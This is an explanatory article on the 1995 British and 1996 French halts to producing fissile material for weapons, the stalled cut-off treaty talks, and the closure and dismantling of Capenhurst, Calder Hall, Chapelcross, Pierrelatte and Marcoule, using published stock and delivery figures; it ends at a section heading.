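# The British and French halts in fissile material production and the dismantling of Pierrelatte and Marcoule

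## What is a fissile material production halt?

A fissile material production halt is a state's declared end to making highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium for nuclear weapons. Britain announced one in April 1995, and France followed in February 1996 under President Jacques Chirac. France then began dismantling the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte and the plutonium complex at Marcoule, the two sites in the lower Rhône valley that had made its weapon material. In 2008 and 2009 it showed both sites to diplomats, experts and journalists.

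Fissile material here means material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Making it is the slow and expensive part of building a bomb. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, put the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1,600 tonnes, give or take 300, enough for more than 60,000 weapons. There were also some 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, about half of it civilian.

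### Two routes to the material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically, an enrichment plant must separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Pierrelatte used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more often, and the plant repeats the step over a very long series of stages. Newer plants spin the gas in centrifuges instead. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90% or more. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%.

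The standard measure of the effort is the separative work unit (SWU), which also serves as the measure of a plant's capacity. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and W of waste, each with its own fraction x of uranium-235, the work is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Enriching natural uranium to 4% uranium-235, the level of reactor fuel, takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. If the plant discards its waste at 0.3% uranium-235, the formula gives about 193 SWU to produce one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium. About 128 of those SWU are needed to reach 4%.

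Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which is well suited to weapons. If the fuel stays in the reactor for long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons and complicates weapon design. Military operators therefore remove the fuel early to obtain weapon-grade plutonium, which is low in plutonium-240. A production reactor is one that a state builds or uses to make plutonium or tritium for weapons.

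At this point the plutonium is still inside intensely radioactive fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. A state therefore needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant to produce plutonium for bombs.

### What "for explosive purposes" leaves out

None of this equipment is inherently military. The same stages or centrifuges that make 90% enriched uranium also make 4% enriched uranium, and a power company can use the same chemistry to recycle its fuel. Civil plutonium is less convenient for a weapon designer than weapon-grade plutonium, but this is a weak barrier to its use in weapons. Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reviewed the definitions in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 2* (1996) and concluded that all plutonium is potentially usable in weapons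 unless at least 80% of it is the isotope plutonium-238, and practically no stock meets that threshold. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that a country already separating plutonium from power-reactor fuel could turn it into weapons within weeks. In 2009 it counted France and Britain among the five countries then separating plutonium this way. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant could build a crude one and have plutonium in six months to a year.

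Governments therefore define a production halt by purpose. British ministers spoke of fissile material "for explosive purposes", and the usual United Nations formula is "for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Either wording allows a civil enrichment plant to keep running. Other states rely on safeguards to tell whether the plant is keeping to its declared use. These are inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or by Euratom, the European nuclear authority.

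The wording also doesn't cover submarine fuel. A naval reactor is not an explosive, so a state could produce new uranium enriched to 90% for its submarines after announcing a halt without breaking its commitment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that the United States, Russia and Britain could eliminate 200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium held in naval reserves, enough for 8,000 weapons, if they followed France and moved their naval reactors to low-enriched fuel.

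Weapon designers use tritium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen, to boost the yield of a warhead. It is not fissile, so a ban on fissile material does not cover it, and states make it in reactors much like those that make plutonium. Tritium decays at about 5% a year, so roughly two fifths of any stock is gone after a decade, while plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half. A government with enough plutonium can therefore stop making it and keep its arsenal for generations, but it must replenish its tritium for as long as its warheads depend on it.

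A halt's biggest omission is the material a state has already made. In 1996 Barnaby estimated that about 90 of the world's 230 tonnes of military plutonium were outside weapons, and that dismantled American and Russian warheads were adding some 14 tonnes a year. He wrote that all five declared nuclear-weapon states were willing to ban production of weapon-grade material because they had stopped or were stopping it. This seems right, since a state that already has enough material gives up little by halting production.

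### Stopping, declaring, dismantling, signing

People use "ended production" loosely for any of four different acts. A state might, for example, have one military enrichment plant and a stockpile of enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for every warhead it wants.

A government can halt fissile material production by shutting down its plant without telling anyone. Neighbouring countries may guess from satellite images that production has stopped, but the government has promised nothing and can restart whenever it likes if the staff and equipment stay in place.

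A government can also announce that it will no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and this announcement is the production halt proper. Breaking that commitment would harm the government politically. The announcement does not change the plant itself, which may stand idle and maintained for twenty years, or switch to making reactor fuel, without contradicting the declaration.

Dismantling a plant means removing or destroying its equipment, which goes much further than shutting it down. Once the compressors and barriers have been scrapped, the state must build a new plant before it can resume producing HEU. But dismantling does not legally bind the state, which may start designing a replacement immediately, and it does not affect existing stocks of fissile material.

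Signing and ratifying a treaty would create that legal duty and probably let inspectors in. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought effective verification would need at least international monitoring of every enrichment and reprocessing plant, and acceptance of the Additional Protocol by every state. The protocol obliges a government to declare all its nuclear-energy activities and gives the IAEA more authority to look for hidden ones. But a treaty of this kind need not require any demolition. Our imaginary state could sign, keep its plant intact, and make power-station fuel there under inspection.

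The order of these steps can also vary. A government might dismantle a worn-out plant to save money without declaring a halt, or dismantle one while a newer plant operates nearby. So one step is weak evidence that a state has taken any of the other three. France stopped production, declared a halt and dismantled its plants. Neither France nor Britain has signed a treaty banning production, because no such treaty exists.

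### The treaty that was meant to follow

The proposed treaty is usually called the fissile material cut-off treaty, or FMCT. Barnaby, in Disarmament Diplomacy, traced the idea from the American Baruch Plan of 1946, through a list of measures that the non-aligned countries urged in the 1960s, to the resolutions that the UN General Assembly passed regularly after 1978. None of these efforts had a chance during the Cold War. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton told the General Assembly that the United States would press for a ban, and the same year the Assembly adopted resolution 48/75 by consensus, recommending a treaty that would be non-discriminatory, multilateral and "internationally and effectively verifiable".

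The task of negotiating a treaty went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body that works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In January 1994 the Conference agreed to appoint a coordinator, the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon, to find out how its members wanted to proceed. He soon found that they disagreed about existing stocks. Some wanted the treaty to cover only future production, while others wanted it to include material already made, because otherwise states with large stockpiles would keep their advantage.

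Shannon never settled the question of past production. On 23 March 1995 he reported agreement on a mandate for a negotiating committee, with the understanding that any delegation could still raise past production once talks began. Barnaby called it a compromise that some might call a fudge, but it gave every government something to vote for. On 4 April the British minister David Davis told Parliament that Britain had supported the 1993 resolution and hoped negotiations would begin soon (Hansard, 1995). Britain announced its halt later that month, when a treaty looked close.

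Kile and Arnett, reviewing the year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted that the Conference had won its mandate but had not formed the committee. Barnaby attributed this partly to staffing, since many delegations lacked the people to negotiate two large treaties at once and the nuclear test ban came first. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 but lapsed when that year's session ended.

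The next opening came in May 2009, when the Conference adopted a programme of work, document CD/1864, that included negotiations on the cut-off. That September, a report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials described the treaty as back at the top of the disarmament agenda. But the Conference could not agree on how to carry out the programme before its session ended, and a programme of work lasts only for the year. Afterwards Pakistan blocked every draft programme, according to *No action on CD/1952*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings. Pakistan objects that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stocks. It was ready to accept CD/1952 itself, a much weaker draft that neither prescribed nor ruled out any outcome. When some diplomats talked of moving the negotiation elsewhere, China's ambassador answered in 2011 that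 this might be easy enough, but that it would be hard for a new forum to have the same effect, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Concluding plenary of the Chinese presidency*. His point has some force, because a cut-off treaty without the states still producing would mostly bind those that had already stopped.

Since then the Conference has mainly discussed procedure. In June 2024 it set up five subsidiary bodies to cover its agenda, in a decision reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The agenda for this year has no separate item for fissile material, which falls under the general heading of ending the arms race (Conference on Disarmament, 2026). In mid-August, Pakistan took the last rotating presidency of the 2026 session, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported, and became responsible for steering the annual report. Its ambassador, Tahir Hussain Andrabi,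 told members not to blame the Conference's machinery for the long impasse, comparing it to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

Most governments still say they want the treaty. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on it passed by 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Support fell short of the consensus of 1993, and governments still disagree about the treaty's scope. Cuba abstained in committee, and the United Nations transcript records its delegate saying that an instrument that only prohibited production would be insufficient.

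The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which obliges its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, offered another forum for progress. Britain and the European Union co-sponsored the United Nations' *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*, a working paper for the treaty's 2026 Review Conference. The conference closed on 22 May with no agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a sentence about Iran, not fissile material. The first draft referred both to moratoriums on producing fissile material and to dismantling or converting the facilities that make it. But by the fourth revision, negotiators had removed or weakened both references, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

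It is less clear who wanted them out. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the five nuclear-weapon states, which include Britain and France, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text, but did not say which government removed which commitments. It is quite possible that Britain and France would have kept a reference to steps they had taken thirty years before, and that another of the five would not. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

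## What did Britain stop in 1995?

In April 1995, 25 years after the NPT took effect, its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it permanently or for a fixed term. Britain wanted a permanent extension. Many non-aligned countries preferred a fixed term, since repeated renewals would let them keep pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, spoke on the second day of the conference, 18 April. Hurd (1995), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review*, accepted that many governments found the treaty discriminatory and thought the nuclear-weapon states slow to disarm. He replied that Britain had given up its tactical weapons at sea, was phasing out its free-fall bombs, and would end the decade with 21% fewer warheads than in the 1970s. To remove any doubts about Britain's commitment to negotiating the cut-off treaty, he then announced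 that "the United Kingdom has ceased the production of fissile material for explosive purposes". He gave no date, plant or quantity before moving on to the size of the American and Russian arsenals.

Hurd said that production had ended, but he did not promise that it would never resume. Usborne (1995), in *Britain bans fissile material for weapons*, nevertheless reported in The Independent that Britain had formally committed itself to ending production, as only Russia and the United States had done before. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) later used a description between these two, calling the halt a "voluntary moratorium", meaning a suspension.

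Usborne judged the announcement more symbolic than practical and thought Hurd had aimed it at the non-aligned countries. A slim majority for permanent extension already seemed likely, but Western diplomats wanted something close to consensus, because the treaty would lose much of its moral force if the extension passed narrowly. On 27 April the Foreign Office minister David Davis said that Britain's steps to address non-aligned concerns had helped to build support for indefinite extension, and he named South Africa, the Philippines and several others, according to Hansard. Those steps also included new assurances to states without nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much the halt itself contributed. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely that May.

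### What ministers would not say

For the next two weeks, MPs questioned the government about Hurd's statement. One asked what it meant for Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site in Cumbria, and Chapelcross, in southern Scotland. Britain had built these two four-reactor power stations in the 1950s to produce both plutonium and electricity. Davis replied by describing the negotiating mandate that the Conference on Disarmament had agreed in Geneva, and did not mention either station.

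Paul Flynn asked Davis when production had ceased. Davis repeated the announcement and added that "it is not our practice to disclose details of past production", according to Hansard for 1 May. Llew Smith asked how international inspectors would verify the halt. Hansard records Davis's reply that Britain had made the announcement to show its commitment to a treaty, that he expected negotiations to begin in June, and that the treaty should include "appropriate verification arrangements". So Britain proposed no check of its own in the meantime, and the negotiations did not begin that June.

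The IAEA was already inspecting some British plants, which it had chosen from a list of civil facilities that Britain had voluntarily provided. It had picked the spent-fuel ponds and plutonium stores at Sellafield and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst in Cheshire, according to the UK government's *The United Kingdom and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which the British delegation circulated three days after Hurd spoke. None of these facilities was a reactor that had made plutonium for weapons.

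Davis gave what was probably his most informative answer when he rejected a German proposal. On the day of Hurd's speech, Germany had suggested a ban on using material from dismantled weapons in new ones. Davis objected that Britain kept only a minimum deterrent and had "no surplus fissile material for explosive purposes", and that recycling allowed it to hold as small a stock as possible (Hansard, 2 May). Britain could build new weapons with the plutonium and uranium from its retired warheads, so a ban on reuse would have restricted it more than the halt did.

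Nobody outside the government could check the claim about surplus, because ministers would not publish figures for the stocks. Lord Henley, a junior defence minister, still declined to comment on them at the end of June, according to Hansard.

### Weapon uranium had stopped in 1962

Britain made its highly enriched uranium in a gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst, which started up in 1953 and served both the weapons programme and civil research. In June 1962 the government decided to reduce the plant's output because it had enough. According to Hansard, the minister responsible, Denzil Freeth, stressed that supplies were fully adequate for a deterrent policy "which has not changed". Hansard also records that when an MP asked that November why the plant was closing, Freeth replied that it would stay open at the lowest level that kept it in production, ready for any later rise in civil or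 military demand.

Demand for weapon uranium from that plant never returned. After the 1998 defence review, the defence secretary, George Robertson, stated in Hansard's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production* that Britain had produced no HEU for defence purposes since 1962. The uranium halt that Hurd announced in 1995 had therefore already been in effect for 33 years.

Britain still needed HEU after 1962, and much of it came from the United States. Under a 1958 defence agreement, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979 and received 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kilograms of tritium in exchange, according to *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the UK government's historical account of the weapons programme's plutonium, published in 2000. The American HEU equalled about a third of the stock that Britain later declared.

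Robertson's date also leaves out a second military plant. In June 1982 the defence secretary, John Nott, announced that British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran the production sites, would need a new plant at Capenhurst for defence work alone. Britain had planned to make part of its HEU there and buy the rest. Under the revised plan, BNFL would enrich natural uranium to an "intermediate level" and the Americans would finish the enrichment. Nott thought this more economical, according to Hansard for that month. By December 1985 the plant was producing, and its output was to meet all foreseeable British defence needs for HEU, Norman Lamont told the Commons, according to Hansard.

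Neither minister defined "intermediate". Even if it meant only the 4% enrichment of reactor fuel, the Cheshire plant would have done about two thirds of the enrichment work needed to make HEU. Robertson was right that Britain had made no HEU for defence since 1962, but his answer was a little misleading, because in the 1980s Britain ran a military enrichment plant whose product was turned into HEU in the United States. Some or all of that HEU may have fuelled submarine reactors, which Hurd's phrase "for explosive purposes" did not cover. The plant must have either shut or come under inspection by 1998, because the government counts all British enrichment as safeguarded since then.

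### When Britain made its last weapon plutonium

The evidence on plutonium is less clear. According to O'Sullivan (2024), Calder Hall and Chapelcross made only electricity from the mid-1960s, but the MPs who questioned Davis in 1995 assumed that both stations were still producing plutonium for weapons. Either is technically possible, because a reactor that generates electricity can also make weapon-grade plutonium, depending on how long its operators leave the fuel in. Britain counts plutonium as weapon-grade if no more than 8% of it is plutonium-240.

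According to the UK government's account of 2000, the stations did not make weapon plutonium continuously. When the military did not need them, their operators ran them for electricity, but the government kept them as "defence stand-by facilities", fuelled with uranium outside safeguards, so that they could resume making weapon plutonium. This would fit O'Sullivan's description for much of the time. The account gives no dates for the military runs.

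It does list, year by year, how much plutonium Sellafield delivered to Aldermaston, the Berkshire site that makes the fissile parts of British warheads. The total since 1952 was 14.7 tonnes. These are the figures from 1980 onwards (British financial years run from April to March).

| Financial years | Plutonium delivered to Aldermaston |
|---|---|
| 1980/81 to 1981/82 | under 0.1 kg a year |
| 1982/83 to 1985/86 | 545 kg in all |
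| 1986/87 to 1988/89 | under 0.1 kg a year |
| 1989/90 to 1994/95 | 1,251 kg in all |
| 1995/96 | 21 kg |
| 1996/97 to 1998/99 | under 0.1 kg a year |

About 1.27 tonnes thus reached the weapons site between April 1989 and March 1996, equal to more than a third of the entire stock in the weapons cycle in 1999. Trident, Britain's current submarine-based missile system, was coming into service during these years. These deliveries are hard to reconcile with Usborne's statement that Britain had "barely" produced weapon material since 1979.

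Some of these deliveries were not new plutonium, because until 1985 Aldermaston sent scrap plutonium back to Sellafield for recovery and later received it again. This can't account for much of the 1.27 tonnes, since Aldermaston returned only 311 kilograms in the last two years of this traffic. The delay between production and delivery is a more serious reason for caution. Fuel has to cool after it leaves the reactor, Sellafield then has to reprocess it, and the separated plutonium can stay in storage for years before delivery.

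According to *Countries*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' set of national profiles, Calder Hall produced military plutonium until 1989, while Chapelcross did so only until 1964 and made tritium afterwards. *UK plutonium and MOX experience*, from the campaign group WISE International, describes Calder Hall as keeping its dual role into the 1990s, which may refer to its stand-by status. A last military run ending in 1989 would fit the delivery figures reasonably well if Sellafield separated and shipped the plutonium over the next few years.

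On this evidence O'Sullivan is about right on plutonium from Chapelcross. But that station also made tritium for warheads, so it was not a purely civil plant, and Calder Hall seems to have returned to weapon work long after the mid-1960s. The MPs were closer to the truth, though a few years out of date. The last irradiation for weapons probably ended around 1989. The last delivery of any size fell in the financial year that began on 1 April 1995, so it came either in the two and a half weeks before Hurd announced the halt or afterwards. A later delivery would not contradict him, since the plutonium could already have been in store. The timing may explain why ministers preferred not to discuss dates.

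The announcement's one practical effect on the reactors was at Calder Hall, which the government afterwards placed under Euratom safeguards and made liable to IAEA inspection. This ended Calder Hall's role as a military reserve, about six years after its last military run. Chapelcross stayed outside safeguards because it was still making tritium.

### The figures of 1998

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in 1997 and began a defence review. In March 1998 the defence minister John Reid still withheld the figures for plutonium holdings on security grounds, according to Hansard. The government published them that July. Its *Strategic Defence Review* (1998) put the defence stocks at 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of HEU and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. These totals included material in warheads and submarine reactor cores, as another minister, John Spellar, explained in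 Hansard.

The government kept the material it needed and placed the rest under safeguards. By the end of August, this included about 4.1 tonnes of plutonium at Sellafield and some 9,000 tonnes of depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium at five sites, according to Hansard for March 2000. A further 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium from Aldermaston was to follow.

| Material | Declared in 1998 | Released to safeguards | Kept for defence |
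|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 t | 4.4 t | 3.2 t |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 t | none | 21.9 t |
| Other uranium | 15,000 t | about 9,000 t | about 6,000 t |

Three years earlier, Davis had claimed that Britain had no surplus. The 0.3 tonnes is easy to reconcile with that claim, because Labour had just cut the planned number of operational warheads from a maximum of 300 to fewer than 200. The 4.1 tonnes is harder to reconcile. It was lower-grade plutonium left over from the years when the two stations ran for electricity or tritium, and the government later conceded in *Plutonium and Aldermaston* that the weapons programme had never required it. Davis's claim holds only if one reads "for explosive purposes" to mean weapon-grade material.

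The government had kept this plutonium from inspectors for a different reason. Anyone who knew the reactors' capabilities and how much lower-grade plutonium they had made could have estimated their output of weapon-grade plutonium. Once ministers decided to publish the weapon stock, much of the reason for secrecy was gone. They continued to withhold the plutonium's isotopic composition (Hansard) and the size of the tritium stock (Hansard, 30 July 1998).

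The review also tightened the halt with an undertaking to stop withdrawing material from safeguards for use in weapons. Britain's inspection agreement allows it, as a nuclear-weapon state, to make withdrawals, but the government undertook that any later ones would be small, unsuitable for weapons and made public. All planned reprocessing would also take place under safeguards. The Chapelcross reactors stayed closed to inspectors, but their spent fuel came under safeguards on arrival at Sellafield. This is a sensible point of control because the plutonium in spent fuel can't be used in weapons until reprocessing separates it.

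These commitments covered much of what Davis had left to the treaty in 1995. But Britain kept its right of withdrawal and agreed only to stop using it. In its 2025 draft report, the government states that it "retains the right to resume" enrichment and reprocessing outside safeguards until there is agreement on a cut-off treaty.

Publishing the stock figures also raised the question of whether they were complete. Government auditors found from delivery records that Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes of plutonium up to March 1999 and that 13.61 tonnes had left it, including in barter shipments, returned scrap, weapon tests and waste. That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the actual stock was 3.51 tonnes, 0.29 tonnes more than expected. In its summary of the audit, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the UK Ministry of Defence blamed poor records from the 1950s and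 early 1960s. It doubted that any nuclear-weapon state could ever account for all its material with absolute accuracy.

An unexplained excess is less worrying than an unexplained loss, but the error was 1.7% of all the plutonium Aldermaston had acquired, and about as large as the stock of weapon-grade plutonium that Britain had just declared surplus. If a government with full access to its own files can be off by that much, an outside inspector could not rule out a hidden reserve of similar size from the records alone. The ministry later did the same accounting for uranium in *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006).

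### Why the British plants closed

Hurd's announcement closed no plants, and there is no sign that Britain ever shut one as a disarmament measure. The Capenhurst diffusion plant, which had made uranium for bombs, lost most of its work in 1962 because the military had enough. It stopped in 1982, after centrifuges, which need far less electricity, had taken over civil enrichment. BNFL dismantled it some years before France dismantled Pierrelatte, but Britain treated the job as industrial clearance. Capenhurst still enriches uranium for reactor fuel, using centrifuges.

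The reactors ran for years after the halt. Calder Hall shut in 2003 and Chapelcross in 2004, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Both were more than 45 years old. Chapelcross was still supplying tritium for the deterrent when its closure came up in Parliament, and the defence minister Lewis Moonie described the decision as BNFL's, as Hansard's *Nuclear Energy* records. Age and poor economics seem to explain the closures much better than arms control does, particularly at Chapelcross, given its continuing military role.

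At Sellafield, military and civil reprocessing were never fully separate. The first plant, B204, recovered plutonium for the early bombs. Its larger successor, B205, opened in 1964 to handle the growing flow of fuel from Magnox reactors, the British type used at Calder Hall and Chapelcross. B205 processed military and civil fuel in the same equipment, at first in separate campaigns to keep the weapon-grade plutonium pure. The civil fuel kept B205 running after 1995, until 2022. By then the last Magnox station had been shut for more than six years and the plant was running out of fuel to reprocess. Thorp, a newer plant for other types of fuel, had stopped in 2018 as its orders came to an end.

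The 4.1 tonnes of plutonium that Britain released from military use in 1998 were already at Sellafield, beside a much larger civil stock. The government has decided to immobilise the plutonium there by locking it into a solid form fit for disposal, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK opts for disposal of plutonium inventory*. If the plan includes the former military plutonium, it will put it further out of weapon makers' reach than safeguards alone can.

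## What did France stop, and why did it decide to dismantle?

France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium in June 1996. Chirac's announcement of February 1996 came between the two. Published dates for the plants disagree, partly because French military and civil work shared so much equipment. The state's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) ran both programmes and never built separate fuel cycles for them, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010). Several plants changed purpose or served two purposes at once, so a plant's closing date is often later than the date its military work ended.

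| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1982 | The low and medium enrichment units at Pierrelatte shut |
| 1984 | G3, the last of Marcoule's three original plutonium reactors, shuts |
| 1992 | Production of weapon plutonium ends |
| January 1996 | France carries out its last nuclear test |
| 22 February 1996 | Chirac announces the halt |
| End of June 1996 | The high enrichment units at Pierrelatte shut, ending HEU production |
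| 1997 | The UP1 reprocessing plant at Marcoule shuts |
| 23 December 2009 | The two Célestin tritium reactors at Marcoule shut |

### The last weapon plutonium

Marcoule's first reactor, G1, began making plutonium in 1956. Two larger ones, G2 and G3, started up in 1958 and 1959 and produced most of the French stock. All three had closed by 1984, eight years before the halt, so something else must have made the plutonium of those last eight years. *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010), France's working paper for that year's NPT review conference, nevertheless lists only these three plutonium reactors.

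The most likely source is the pair of Célestin reactors, which the CEA started up at Marcoule in 1967 and 1968 to make tritium. By the 1970s it was clear that they could make more tritium than French warheads needed, so their operators also used them to make plutonium and special isotopes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials assumed that they began large-scale plutonium production around 1982, as G3 neared the end of its life. It estimated that the two reactors generated about 1.14 million megawatt-days of heat from then until 1991. At 0.6 to 0.7 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, that comes to 700 to 800 kilograms.

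Phénix, a fast-neutron reactor at the same site, probably added more. It generated electricity from 1973 and reportedly bred 1.16 kilograms of fissile material for every kilogram it consumed. The Panel estimated that Phénix had consumed 2,115 kilograms by 1990, which implies a surplus of about 340 kilograms (0.16 × 2,115). The Panel assumed that all of the surplus went to the weapons programme.

These are outsiders' estimates, and France has not published its own figures. But they are consistent with how the CEA ran the two Célestins reactors. When France gave up plutonium production in 1992, it began running them alternately, so tritium production alone evidently did not require both.

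The plutonium halt therefore came in 1992 under Chirac's predecessor, François Mitterrand, the same year France joined the NPT and suspended its nuclear tests. An account of French disarmament by CEA/DAM, the commission's military division, describes Chirac as completing this halt by extending it to highly enriched uranium.

### Pierrelatte closed in two stages

The Pierrelatte plant consisted of four units in series. The low unit enriched natural uranium to about 2% uranium-235, the medium unit raised this to 7%, the high unit to 25%, and the very high unit to 90% or more. The low unit started up in 1964, and the plant began producing HEU with all four units in 1967.

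France told the 2010 conference that the plant had operated from 1964 to 1996. Its owner and operator gave more detail in *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Behar, Guiberteau and colleagues, 2003), reporting that the low and medium units shut in November 1982 and the two high units in June 1996. These dates are compatible, since the diplomats gave the year the first unit started and the year the last one stopped. They conflict, however, with Kanazaki's (2009) Japanese newspaper report from the site, *Nuclear weapons can be eliminated*, in which the low unit ran from 1967 to 1996. The plant as a whole made HEU in those years, and she or her guides probably applied them to the one building she was visiting.

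The owner's date of 1982 for the closure of the lower units is the better one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives the same year, citing the standard reference work on fissile stocks and a presentation at a 1990 conference held by Cogéma, the plant's operator. The panel also explains how Pierrelatte could keep making weapon uranium without its first two units.

Eurodif, a much larger civil enrichment plant on the same site as Pierrelatte, delivered its first low-enriched uranium in 1979. For three years, Pierrelatte's low and medium units enriched some of it further. In 1982 Eurodif reached 3.5%, the level it needed for reactor fuel. From then on its product went to Pierrelatte's high units, which had to cover the gap between 3.5% and 7% themselves.

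This saved the CEA a good deal. A diffusion plant handles by far the most gas at the low-enrichment end, and the two units that closed took up about 70% of Pierrelatte's floor area. Eurodif was also more efficient, because its barriers performed five times as well as Pierrelatte's. Eurodif's capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year was about 36 times the Panel's estimate for Pierrelatte, so supplying the military plant took only a small part of it.

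It also means that a civil plant did most of the enrichment for French weapon uranium after 1982. By the separative work formula, with waste at 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 193 SWU, of which about 122 are needed to reach 3.5%. The 1996 halt closed the units that did the rest. Eurodif was not part of the halt and went on making reactor fuel.

O'Sullivan gives a third date, saying that the last sections of Pierrelatte stopped in 1998, two years after the owner's date. This probably refers to the clean-out, when the plant still had staff and gas in its pipes but no longer enriched uranium. Workers pumped the remaining uranium hexafluoride out of the equipment and rinsed the high units with a reactive gas to recover solid deposits. Behar and colleagues wrote that this first step of decommissioning took two years. France's disarmament ambassador, Joëlle Bourgois, also said that "final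 shut-down operations" at both sites would begin in 1998 (Bourgois (1998), in *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

### What ran on after the halt

UP1, the reprocessing plant that had separated the plutonium for French weapons since 1958, kept operating after the military stopped needing it. CEA/DAM states that it made no military plutonium after 1992. The fuel it reprocessed after that probably came mostly from France's gas-graphite power stations, a type closely related to G2 and G3 that the country was retiring. Sellafield's B205 was used similarly in its later years. UP1 shut in 1997, and dismantling began the same year.

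The Célestin reactors ran for much longer. France still needed tritium for its warheads, and since tritium is not fissile, making it did not breach the 1996 commitment. Tritium production depended on the earlier uranium programme, however, because the Célestins used highly enriched uranium (HEU) as fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that one reactor running at three quarters of capacity used about 145 kilograms of HEU a year. At that rate, the Célestins would have needed up to two tonnes between the end of production at Pierrelatte and their own closure. France gave up its only source of HEU while a military programme was still consuming it, which suggests that its stock was ample.

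The reactors could also still have made plutonium, as they had in the 1980s. After 1997 France no longer had a military plant to separate it, but it still had large civil ones at La Hague in Normandy. For more than thirteen years after Chirac's announcement, the halt on plutonium depended partly on how France chose to operate the Célestins. France closed them with little notice or explanation. Less than four months later it submitted the working paper calling itself the only state to have "closed and dismantled all of its facilities" for weapon material. That claim would have been hard to defend while the Célestins were running, and even in 2010 it left out both them and Phénix.

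### The announcement of February 1996

*Chirac orders radical military shake-up* (Dejevsky, 1996), published in The Independent on the morning of 22 February 1996, reported that the president would explain a sweeping defence reform on television that evening. Most of the advance interest was in conscription, which he was expected to abolish, and in mergers among arms manufacturers. The end of fissile material production was a small item by comparison. Kanazaki and the International Panel on Fissile Materials both date it to February. CEA/DAM dates it to January, probably confusing it with the end of nuclear testing, which came that month.

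The reform went well beyond the production plants. It included:

- scrapping the 18 land-based missiles on the Plateau d'Albion in Provence, and 30 short-range Hadès missiles, which had worried France's neighbours
- cutting the ballistic-missile submarine fleet from five boats to four and withdrawing the ageing Mirage IVP bombers, according to NTI's *France Nuclear Overview*
- closing the nuclear test centre in the Pacific

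The government also published a summary of the reform, *The new-style Armed Forces* (1996), with one sentence on the production plants. Pierrelatte and Marcoule were to close because France needed less material, had enough in stock and could recycle what it recovered from dismantled weapons. These reasons fit the rest of the reform, which retired two missile systems. France therefore needed fewer warheads, and could use plutonium and uranium from the retired ones to make new ones. British ministers had relied on the same kind of recycling the year before.

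When Kanazaki asked an official in 2009 why production had ended, the official gave the same explanation more bluntly: "Because we've stockpiled enough, though I can't say how much we have."

The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought that France's large stock might be left over from an expansion that never happened. In the early 1980s France was considering a large force of tactical weapons, including neutron bombs, which by some estimates would have required another 5 to 10 tonnes of plutonium. An American naval research centre expected French forces to grow dramatically by the mid-1990s, but the Cold War ended before they did. The Panel's explanation is inferred from old plans and its own stock estimates, but it would explain how France could stop production without any sign of shortage. France had also stopped using HEU in its naval reactors by 2010 at the latest, so it had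 less reason than Britain to worry about future submarine fuel.

### Why France did not keep the plants in reserve

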